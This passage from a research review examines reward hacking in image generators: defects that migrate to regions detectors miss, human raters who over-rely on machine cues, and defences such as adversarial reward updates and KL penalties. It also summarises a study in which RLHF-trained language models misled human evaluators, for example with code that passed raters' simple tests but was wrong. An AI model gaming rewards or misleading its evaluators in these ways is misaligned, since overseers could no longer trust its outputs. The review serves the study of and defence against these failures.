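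But Wu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that their large reward models resist reward hacking. As evidence, they report that late in training, rewards still varied a lot from image to image with the 26B model but settled into a narrow range with the 1B and 2B models. They interpret a narrow range as a sign that the generator has collapsed into uniform, high-scoring images.

High variance is evidence against that kind of collapse, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of reward hacking. Suppose half of a generator's images score 0.9 because their fused fingers no longer affect the reward, and the other half score 0.3. The variance is high even though half the images exploit the reward. Reward models of different sizes may also spread their scores differently. One that mostly gives scores of 0.05 or 0.95 will show more variance than one that stays near 0.5, even on the same images.

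A more direct test would track human ratings during training to see whether they fall while the reward rises. In the language-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxy reward models stayed reliable for longer. The RewardDance result is consistent with that, but its human scores cover only how well the images match their prompts. The paper's sample instructions for the reward model also concern prompt match. They list object consistency, text accuracy, style and environment, so even a very large model that follows them closely might give fused fingers little weight.

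## Studies of people who judge images with machine cues

People who rate images with a machine aid may overlook flaws that the aid didn't mark. No published experiment seems to have compared people's ratings of generated images with and without an aid's heatmaps, boxes or critiques, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained a generator on aided ratings. The closest evidence comes from radiology, where software has marked suspicious areas for radiologists for decades, and from studies of people who check text with a language model's help.

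### Cues in image annotation

Zhang, Sun and colleagues gave annotators a weaker kind of cue for the SalArt-VQA images with a defect added by editing. They showed the original beside the edited version to help annotators isolate the changed region. The comparison probably also drew attention away from flaws that both versions shared, though we can't tell from the labels what annotators would have found without it.

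In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), raters painted over the artifacts themselves, without machine marks. Extreme disagreements about how much of an image was defective disappeared, whereas scores on a rating scale remained unstable even with six raters. But raters who agree may still have missed artifacts, since they can all overlook the same ones.

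The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers experiments in which people saw maps of the pixels that influenced a model's decision. In one experiment, people classified degraded digits. The maps did not make them more accurate and had mixed effects on how often they agreed with the model. These results may not apply to artifact heatmaps, which mark particular places as defective rather than explain a decision about the whole image.

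### Marked and unmarked cancers

Computer-aided detection in mammography is a closer parallel, because the software marks places on a breast X-ray and a person then makes the decision. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied the effect of wrong or missing marks. They used X-rays of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately chose cases so that the aid failed on 20 of the 30 cancers. Twenty professional readers examined the X-rays with the aid's marks, and 19 others later examined them without the marks. The table shows how often the readers decided to send the women with cancer for further tests.

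| Aid's output | Cancers | Referred without the aid | Referred with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Marks only in other places | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| No marks | 9 | 46% | 21% |

The difference was largest for cancers without any marks, where aided readers made less than half as many correct referrals as unaided readers. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, or may have noticed something suspicious and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. Similarly, an image rater could never look at the chair leg, or could notice the bend and assume it is part of the design.

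The comparison is limited because the two groups were different people and the researchers could not assign them at random. They planned the second study only after the surprising results of the first. The aided readers also referred fewer of the correctly marked cancers and slightly fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to refer anyone. If that reluctance explains the whole 9-point gap for correctly marked cancers and lowered the other referral rates by the same amount, the gap it leaves unexplained would be 16 points instead of 25 for unmarked cancers, and 4 instead of 13 for cancers with misplaced marks. The evidence for an effect is therefore stronger for missing marks than for misplaced ones.

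Six experienced readers reviewed the cancers afterward, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. With those cancers excluded, the referral rate for unmarked cancers was 54 percent unaided and 33 percent aided, so the gap remained.

An earlier trial found no such harm. Fifty readers examined 180 cases both with and without the aid, and it made no significant difference to their average accuracy. But only about 16 cases were cancers that the aid missed, too few to measure its effect on them well. A test of aided image ratings could also include too few missed defects if most of its defects were malformed hands that the aid marks correctly.

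The 20 aided readers had all taken part in that trial, where the aid missed about a third of the cancers. In the new set it missed two thirds, but nobody told the readers that the rate had changed. Only ten returned a questionnaire about the differences. Four of them thought the aid had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

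The same thing could happen while a generator trains against an aid. If the generator learns to conceal malformed hands, the aid's detection rate on new images falls. Raters who learned to trust the aid on the base model's images may mistake the missing boxes for a sign that the hands have improved.

### Warnings and the timing of marks

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested whether warnings reduce over-reliance. Each of their three experiments had 40 participants without medical training, who learned to recognize a few example masses and then searched for them in mammograms. When an image contained a mass, a red box surrounded it 60 percent of the time, appeared elsewhere 20 percent of the time, and was absent 20 percent of the time.

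In the first experiment, participants missed the fewest masses when the box was in the right place and the most when it was in the wrong place. All of them had the aid, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it. Kunar and Watson cite earlier laboratory studies, including work by Drew and colleagues, in which people missed more targets with a misplaced or missing mark than with no aid.

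A mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer had no effect. In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that the boxes were often wrong and to ignore them. When the box was misplaced, these participants missed fewer cancers than participants encouraged to use the boxes, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.04) and the boxes still influenced them. The third experiment repeated this with cancers in only 10 percent of images, and the warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

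In the second experiment, the warning also had no clear effect on misses in images without a box. A developer could therefore expect less from warning image raters, because when there is no box, raters have no cue to doubt.

Showing the marks later may work better. Kunar and Watson describe an earlier experiment in which people missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared only after they had examined the image. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* gives the likely reason that readers who see the marks last can first do their usual systematic search, while marks shown from the start may change how they search. However, Alberdi and colleagues had told their readers to study the X-rays before looking at the marks, and those readers still did worse on unmarked cancers. Software that hides the boxes until a rater has finished an unaided search would enforce the order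 more reliably than an instruction.

Two differences make it hard to predict the size of the effect for generated images. Kunar and Watson's images contained at most one mass, but the violinist image has two defects, one correctly marked and one unmarked. After finding the bad hand, a rater might stop searching or might look more closely at the rest of the image. Kunar and Watson's participants also answered in under two seconds on average, whereas SDG-30K's annotators spent about two minutes per image. Over-reliance on the cues could be weaker in such careful work and stronger when people vote quickly between two pictures.

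### An illustrative calculation

Over-reliance can make an aid helpful for hands and harmful for backgrounds. Suppose an aid finds 90 percent of hand defects and 20 percent of background defects. Raters without the aid find 60 percent of either kind. With the aid, they accept every correct mark but find only 40 percent of the unmarked defects. These numbers are invented for illustration. The aided detection rates are

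hands: 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.94

backgrounds: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.52

So the aid raises detection of hand defects from 60 to 94 percent but lowers detection of background defects from 60 to 52 percent. If both kinds of defect are equally common, overall detection rises from 60 to 73 percent. A developer who looked only at that figure would conclude that the aid was worth using.

In general, let u be the share of defects that unaided raters find, v the share of unmarked defects that aided raters find, and d the share that the aid marks. The aid improves detection in a kind of region only if

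d > (u − v) / (1 − v)

Here the right-hand side is 0.20 / 0.60, or one third, so the aid would harm detection wherever it marks fewer than a third of the defects. Li and colleagues' detector would exceed that threshold for both anatomy and objects, since it marks 85 percent of anatomy defects and 55 percent of object defects. With its marks, the same raters would find 91 percent of the anatomy defects and 73 percent of the object defects.

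Uneven detection matters for training even when the aid improves detection everywhere. If a preference reward reproduced the invented ratings exactly and penalized every detected defect equally, training in the penalty model would favour a change that breaks up to 0.94 / 0.52 ≈ 1.8 backgrounds for each hand it repairs. The limit would be 1 with unaided ratings and 4.5 with the aid's marks alone, so human raters reduce the aid's bias but don't remove it. Over-reliance causes only part of the remaining bias. Raters who still found 60 percent of the unmarked defects would detect 96 percent of hand defects and 68 percent of background defects, and the limit would be 1.4.

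Contrary to these assumptions, real raters would reject some correct marks and would also have difficulty with many of the cases the aid misses. Even professional readers referred only 81 percent of the correctly marked cancers. Without any aid, they referred 90 percent of the cancers that the aid marked correctly but only 46 percent of those it left unmarked, so the same cases were often hard for both the readers and the aid.

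Unaided people may also notice bad objects less reliably than bad anatomy. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people tried to tell generated images from photographs. After the researchers set aside the easiest images, accuracy was close to guessing (40 to 60 percent) for 32.8 percent of the images with functional implausibilities, such as objects that could not work as drawn, and for 21.4 percent of those with anatomical defects. If the same holds for marking defects, raters would be least able to make up for what the aid misses on objects, where it is weakest.

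### Help for people who check text

Language-model developers have a similar problem when people judge long or technical answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes showing raters a model's critiques to extend human judgement, but warns that raters given a ready-made answer and a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of a model's output cause this. Raters checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from a second model that searched the web. Separate groups saw different parts of the second model's output, and the analysis covered 280 sentences on which that model had low confidence.

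Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations judged 79.3 percent of sentences correctly when the model's verdict was right, compared with 71.3 percent for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they judged 64.0 percent correctly, compared with 61.5 percent for unaided raters, so the quotations did not reduce accuracy. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict reached 86 percent when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

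An image aid could imitate the more successful version by enlarging parts of the picture without saying whether they are defective. But if it enlarged only hands and faces, it would still draw attention away from the chair. The quotations in the text study all concerned the sentence being judged, whereas a crop of one region contains no evidence about another.

The benefit also depended on the raters' experience. In a later round, after the pool of raters had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The quotations no longer helped with the low-confidence sentences, and raters who saw the full output with verdicts and confidence were less accurate than those with no aid. Testing an aid only once, at the start of a long annotation project, could therefore be misleading.

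Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. In one kind of help, raters saw up to three possible answers from the model Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters.

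| Help | Model wrong: unaided | Model wrong: aided | Model right: change with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5 percent without help to 61.7 and 64.5 percent with it. But the aided raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. On detailed unsafe plans, for instance, their accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 and 84.9 percent, though it rose on safe plans. This resembles the mammography result, in which aided readers cleared slightly more healthy women and missed more cancers.

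Showing alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the correct answer was listed, raters who picked a listed answer chose the correct one only 11 percent of the time on one set of questions and 16 percent on another. They didn't know which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they couldn't have been deferring to its ranking. The reasons given for the wrong answers may have been more convincing.

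Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the help may have caused the differences. They also classified questions by the model's separate answer, which could differ from the advice that raters saw. A wrong answer on the screen can mislead a rater, while an unmarked chair leg only fails to attract attention. The mammography study is the better guide to missing marks, despite its age and small size.

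### Training on human approval

None of these experiments trained a model on the resulting judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied such training in language models, though without aids for the raters, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on automatic rewards that stood in for human approval, then asked people to judge within a time limit whether the outputs were correct.

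| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a story, general preference reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The programming result most closely resembles artifact migration. The reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests for each problem, because human raters also tended to write a few simple tests. After training, incorrect programs often passed every test that the raters wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier model's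 program. Its errors were in cases the rater had not checked, much as image defects might end up in regions that raters seldom inspect.

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and dispute how much the experiment shows about ordinary training. They found that the reward model in the story task never received the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The code also cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer.

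They then repeated the training with the general preference reward, a newer language model and full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the models in the other two settings, so their work weakens the story results more than the programming result.

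They did find problems in the programming set-up. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. This could explain why the trained model's programs were less readable. It doesn't explain as well why incorrect programs passed the raters' tests, which one would expect if the model was rewarded for passing simple tests.

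The dispute suggests that, for images, the result depends on how much the reward can learn about the neglected defects. A reward model that could not see the story had almost no basis for judging whether an answer was correct. A preference reward trained on aided ratings would have more information, because it receives the whole image and, in the invented example, raters still notice 52 percent of background defects. Training on this reward would probably neglect backgrounds less than training in the story experiment neglected correct answers, unless raters relied on the aid much more heavily.

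### Labels made without machine boxes

Over-reliance can also distort the data that researchers use to test an aid. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in SDG-30K by showing the annotators no machine-made boxes or descriptions. Gemini added the importance scores afterward and was instructed not to add, remove or move any box, so its errors could affect a defect's score but not whether the defect is in the data.

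This protects the estimate of how many defects an aid misses. The invented aid finds 20 of every 100 background defects. Unaided annotators would label 60 of the 100. If their misses were unrelated to the aid's, the aid would have found 12 of those 60, which gives the correct rate of 20 percent. Annotators who saw the aid's boxes would label only 52 defects, including all 20 the aid marked, so the aid would appear to find 38 percent.

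For hands, the same mistake would raise the apparent detection rate only from 90 to 96 percent. The aid would seem about 2.5 times as likely to find a hand defect as a background defect, when the true ratio is 4.5, so a developer would underestimate the pressure to replace hand defects with background defects. A new detector trained on such labels would also learn to treat many of the defects the old aid missed as clean regions.

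Unaided labels can't reveal defects that people and the detector both overlook. If people tend to miss the same faint background flaws as the detector, its measured detection rate in the background will still be too high.

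## Trials of defences against reward hacking

Researchers have tried to prevent reward hacking in image generators by retraining the reward model during the training run, smoothing the reward, keeping the generator close to its base model or to a fixed set of images, or combining several scorers. In most trials, these defences produced better images at a similar reward. But the researchers scored whole images, so the results don't show directly whether a defence would stop defects from moving to regions where the aid detects them poorly.

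### A reward model that keeps learning

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, developed Adv-GRPO, which updates the reward model along with the generator. In one version, the generator is Stable Diffusion 3 and the reward model starts out as PickScore:

1. The generator makes 16 images for a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. GRPO updates the generator.
3. The program compares the average score of the generated images with that of a set of reference images.
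4. If the generated images score higher, the program treats this as a sign of reward hacking. It retrains the last two layers of the reward model's image encoder to score reference images high and generated images low.
5. The generator continues training against the updated reward model.

The retraining minimizes the average of

−log R(reference) − log(1 − R(generated))

where R is a score between 0 and 1. If a reference image scores 0.6 and a generated one 0.9, the two terms are 0.51 and 2.30, so the retraining mainly lowers the generated image's score. The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so they can contain artifacts too.

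Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 from Flow-GRPO with a fixed reward, while the base model scored 21.70. Twelve expert raters then compared images for 100 prompts. They preferred Adv-GRPO to Flow-GRPO on image quality, which included distortions and artifacts, in 70 percent of comparisons. Part of the fixed-reward generator's score evidently came from image changes that people disliked.

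Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reward's bias remained. The Adv-GRPO generator won 72.6 percent of comparisons with the base model on aesthetics but did worse on image quality. The team also trained a generator to write readable text. The text-reading program that supplied this reward can't be retrained in the same way, so they added a reward for similarity to the reference images. People preferred this generator to the base model for how well its images matched the prompt, but its aesthetics were slightly worse.

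### What an updated detector could catch

A frozen detector that does not flag malformed chairs will keep missing them, however many the generator produces. An updated detector could learn that a malformed chair is a sign of a generated image, but only if malformed chairs are less common in the reference images than in the generated ones.

Even then, the signal may be weak. Suppose 60 percent of generated images and 40 percent of reference images contain a malformed chair. A classifier that used only the chairs would be right 60 percent of the time. If a slight colour cast identified generated images 95 percent of the time, the retrained model would probably learn the colour cast first and might learn little about chairs.

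Adv-GRPO could also retrain PickScore too late. It does so only when the generated images outscore the references, and chair defects could increase for some time before that happens. The retraining changes only the last two layers of the encoder, so it can't recover details of the chair that earlier layers have discarded.

Updating the detector is better suited to countering concealment. A generator might learn a faint texture that hides fused fingers from the detector. The reference images won't have that texture, so retraining can teach the detector to count it against an image. The generator may find another trick, but no single trick will work indefinitely.

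Another version of Adv-GRPO covers the image more evenly. It uses DINOv2, a general vision model trained without human labels, to compute features for the whole image and for many small patches. A small classifier learns to distinguish generated images from reference images using these features. The reward is 70 percent the whole-image score and 30 percent the average score over randomly chosen patches.

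A background patch is as likely to be chosen as a patch of the same size on a hand. But a bent chair leg that covers 2 percent of the patches would directly affect only about 0.6 percent of the reward. People preferred this version to the base model on aesthetics, quality and prompt match, with a win rate of 72.4 percent on aesthetics. Mao and colleagues also describe its backgrounds as richer. More objects in the background mean more chances for defects, so a count of background defects would have been useful.

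### Smoothing the reward

Direct reward fine-tuning can produce tiny pixel changes that raise the score without improving the picture (see the theory section). Training finds these changes quickly because the reward rises steeply towards them, but a small change to the image in another direction removes most of the gain.

Kim and Sim designed RSA-FT to remove the advantage of such peaks. It replaces the reward r with the lowest reward among nearby images:

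r̃(x) = lowest r(x + ε) for any pixel change ε of size less than ρ

Finding the exact minimum would take too much computation, so the program takes one small step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest and scores the resulting image. It also makes a small temporary change to the generator's weights, again in the direction that lowers the reward. The reward model needs no retraining.

One trial of smoothing used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and AlignProp, a form of direct reward fine-tuning, with the preference model HPSv2 as the reward. Training lowered the PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21 without smoothing, but raised it to 21.53 with smoothing. The reward itself also ended higher with smoothing, with an HPSv2 score of 32.02 instead of 24.93. The gains with other training methods were smaller.

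Seventeen participants in a study preferred the look of the images made with smoothing in 57 to 65 percent of comparisons, depending on the generator and training method. Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive.

Smoothing the reward should work better against concealing artifacts than against moving them to where the detector can't recognize them, because it lowers an image's reward only if a tiny change to the image would lower it. Suppose a faint texture raises the reward for a violinist with fused fingers from 0.3 to 0.9, but a tiny pixel change brings it back to 0.3. The smoothed reward is then 0.3, so adding the texture gains nothing. Now suppose the hands are correct but the chair leg is bent, and the detector can't recognize bent chair legs. The reward is 0.9 and stays near 0.9 after any tiny change, so smoothing has almost no effect.

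The size of the change also limits the protection against concealment. Kim and Sim got the best results with ρ = 0.01. If that limit covers all 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 image together, an evenly spread change would alter each value by only about 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the smallest step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004. A defect that stays hidden under slightly larger changes could therefore keep its reward. The experiments used preference rewards, so the effect on an artifact detector is untested.

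### The cost of staying close to the base model

A KL penalty limits any exploit, including one in a blind spot. It might prevent artifacts from moving to unflagged regions if a generator can at first repair hands without harming chairs, and has to trade one against the other only after longer training. But the same limit holds back legitimate improvement. *iADD* (2026), for instance, found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking but that its own method performed better without one.

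In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained the model on two tasks: writing readable text and drawing the right objects in the right number and positions. They did not use the preference model HPSv3 in training.

| Training method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training | Object score | HPSv3 after object training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
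| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The ordinary KL penalty kept the HPSv3 score above the base model's, but it lowered text accuracy by 6 points and the object task score by 13. GARDO avoided these losses and kept most of the protection, although its HPSv3 score fell below the base model's on the object task.

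Both GRPO runs in the table leave out GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation. With the division, scores of 0.503, 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so meaningless differences can cause full-sized updates. Removing the division raised HPSv3 only slightly, from 8.11 to 8.32 on the text task. Removing it could still help against concealment, because when four violinists have equally malformed hands, an accidental difference in the detector's response would no longer count as much as a real repair.

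### Penalizing only suspicious images

GARDO applies the KL penalty to only about 10 percent of the images. To choose them, it ranks each batch with the training reward and with two other scorers, an aesthetic model and ImageReward. If w is the share of the batch that an image outranks, its suspicion score is

U = w(training reward) − average w(other scorers)

GARDO applies the penalty to the images with the highest U and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

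Suppose an image of the violinist has clean hands but a bent chair leg, and an artifact detector ranks it above 90 percent of the batch. If the other scorers detect the bent leg and rank the image above only 40 percent of the batch on average, U is 0.50 and the penalty probably applies. If they also miss the leg and rank the image above 85 percent on average, U is 0.05 and the image is not penalized.

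The two scorers that He and colleagues chose would probably do little to prevent artifacts. In Hong and colleagues' paired-image test, an aesthetic score did worse than random guessing and ImageReward was only moderately accurate. A developer would need at least one scorer that responds to malformed objects.

GARDO also sets no fixed limit on total drift, because it periodically replaces the KL penalty's anchor model with the current generator so that the penalty doesn't block further progress. If the generator has begun to draw worse chairs by then, the new anchor will draw them worse too.

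### Repairing GRPO's own limit

GRPO already limits each update through the ratio of a denoising step's probabilities under the new and old weights. It stops reinforcing an above-average image once this ratio exceeds a set value slightly above 1. *GRPO-Guard* shows why the limit fails in flow-matching models. The average logarithm of the ratio is

−‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²Δt)

where Δμ is how far the update has shifted the centre of the step's possible outcomes, and σ²Δt is the variance of the noise added at that step. This average is negative after any shift, because the sampled outcomes came from the old weights and tend to fit the new ones less well. In the Flow-GRPO runs, the ratios for above-average images never reached the upper limit, so nothing restrained the updates that reinforced them.

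The method adds the missing amount back, rescales the ratio and evens out the size of the updates across denoising steps. On the text task, it earned almost as much reward as Flow-GRPO, with an accuracy of 0.93 compared with 0.94. The average of three held-out quality scores, scaled so that the base model scores 1, was 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Flow-GRPO.

A working limit slows every strong update, whether the update repairs a hand or distorts a chair, and contains no information about defects that the reward misses. The paper acknowledges that the limit can't remove reward hacking caused by the reward model's shortcomings.

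The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* reports that, in the early denoising steps, an over-trained Flow-GRPO generator produced little more than the main subjects, such as a dog and a table. Background defects could then become rarer only because there was less background. A test for migration would therefore have to count defects per visible object as well as per image.

### Staying close to data

The KL penalty has a weakness, according to *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The penalty compares the trained generator with the base model on partly denoised images that the trained generator produces. As these images become more unusual, the base model's predictions become a poorer guide because it has had less training on similar images. In one experiment on a video generator, a strong penalty kept the measured divergence stable,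 but noise textures still appeared.

Their method, DDRL, instead adds the generator's original training loss on a fixed set of images or videos, much as DiffDoctor does with real images. These examples can be real or come from the base model. In a test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that used the base model's own images, DDRL raised text accuracy from 0.566 to 0.823, slightly below Flow-GRPO's 0.845. But people preferred DDRL's images more often, and its share of wins in pairwise votes was 22.1 percentage points higher than Flow-GRPO's.

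DDRL could partly protect a region that the aid ignores, because the extra loss covers every part of the stored images. If those images include well-drawn chairs, the loss will tend to rise when the generator gets worse at drawing chairs. But a thin chair leg contributes little to an average over the whole image. The protection also depends on which images are stored. Real photographs would push the generator toward well-formed chairs, but samples from the invented base model would contain 40 malformed chairs per 100 images and would train the generator to keep making them.

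### Adding a second detector

Developers can also combine several rewards, as Hong and colleagues did with ArtifactReward, but the weights can be difficult to choose. When Mao and colleagues trained a generator on both PickScore and text accuracy, accuracy reached 0.91 but the PickScore was 21.60, slightly below the base model's.

A second detector can reduce the pressure to replace one kind of defect with another that is caught less often, depending on which defects it catches. Suppose both detectors catch 85 percent of malformed hands and 55 percent of malformed chairs. If the reward adds their penalties, training still favours breaking up to 1.55 chairs per repaired hand (1.70 / 1.10), even if the two detectors miss different chairs. A second detector with the opposite strengths, 55 percent for hands and 85 percent for chairs, would lower the limit to 1.

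The overlap between their misses matters if the reward instead gives one penalty whenever either detector flags a defect.

| Detectors | Hands caught | Chairs caught | Limit on chairs broken per repaired hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 85% | 55% | 1.55 |
| Two, with unrelated misses | 98% | 80% | 1.23 |
| Two, with identical misses | 85% | 55% | 1.55 |
| Two, with unrelated misses on hands but mostly shared misses on chairs | 98% | 64% | 1.53 |

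In the last row, the second detector catches only a fifth of the flawed chairs that the first one misses. The pair is clearly more accurate than a single detector, but the generator's incentive to move artifacts from hands to chairs is almost unchanged. Flagging an image whenever either detector does also adds false alarms. If each detector flags 44 percent of clean images, as the one used in BoxFlow-GRPO does, and their errors are unrelated, together they flag 69 percent.

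### Do detectors miss the same defects?

Detectors trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. The heatmap model of Liang and colleagues, ImageDoctor and the DiffDoctor detector were all trained on RichHF-18K. If its annotators overlooked a bent chair leg, all three were trained to treat that region as clean. DiffDoctor's additional data may correct some of these errors, but it is unclear how much the three detectors' misses overlap.

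Whole-image scorers seem to share weaknesses. When *GRPO-Guard* tested ordinary Flow-GRPO training on PickScore, three held-out scores rose, HPSv2 from 0.293 to 0.329, ImageReward from 1.06 to 1.40 and UnifiedReward from 3.31 to 3.46. But the example images show distorted body proportions and nearly the same face from different starting noise. The paper doesn't count these faults, and the images may have improved enough in other ways to justify the higher scores. Still, a developer who relied on the three scores would have had no warning of the faults.

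Similar training may explain part of this. Mao and colleagues point out that HPS and PickScore both started from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and then learned from human preferences. The same concern applies to RSA-FT, which Kim and Sim tested mainly by training on HPSv2 and checking with PickScore and ImageReward. They note that such checks are meaningful only if one model's strengths offset another's weaknesses.

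Vision-language models also seem to fail on many of the same defects. In the SalArt-VQA test, the other 19 models together succeeded on only about a third of the cases that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, partly because many of them were weak overall.
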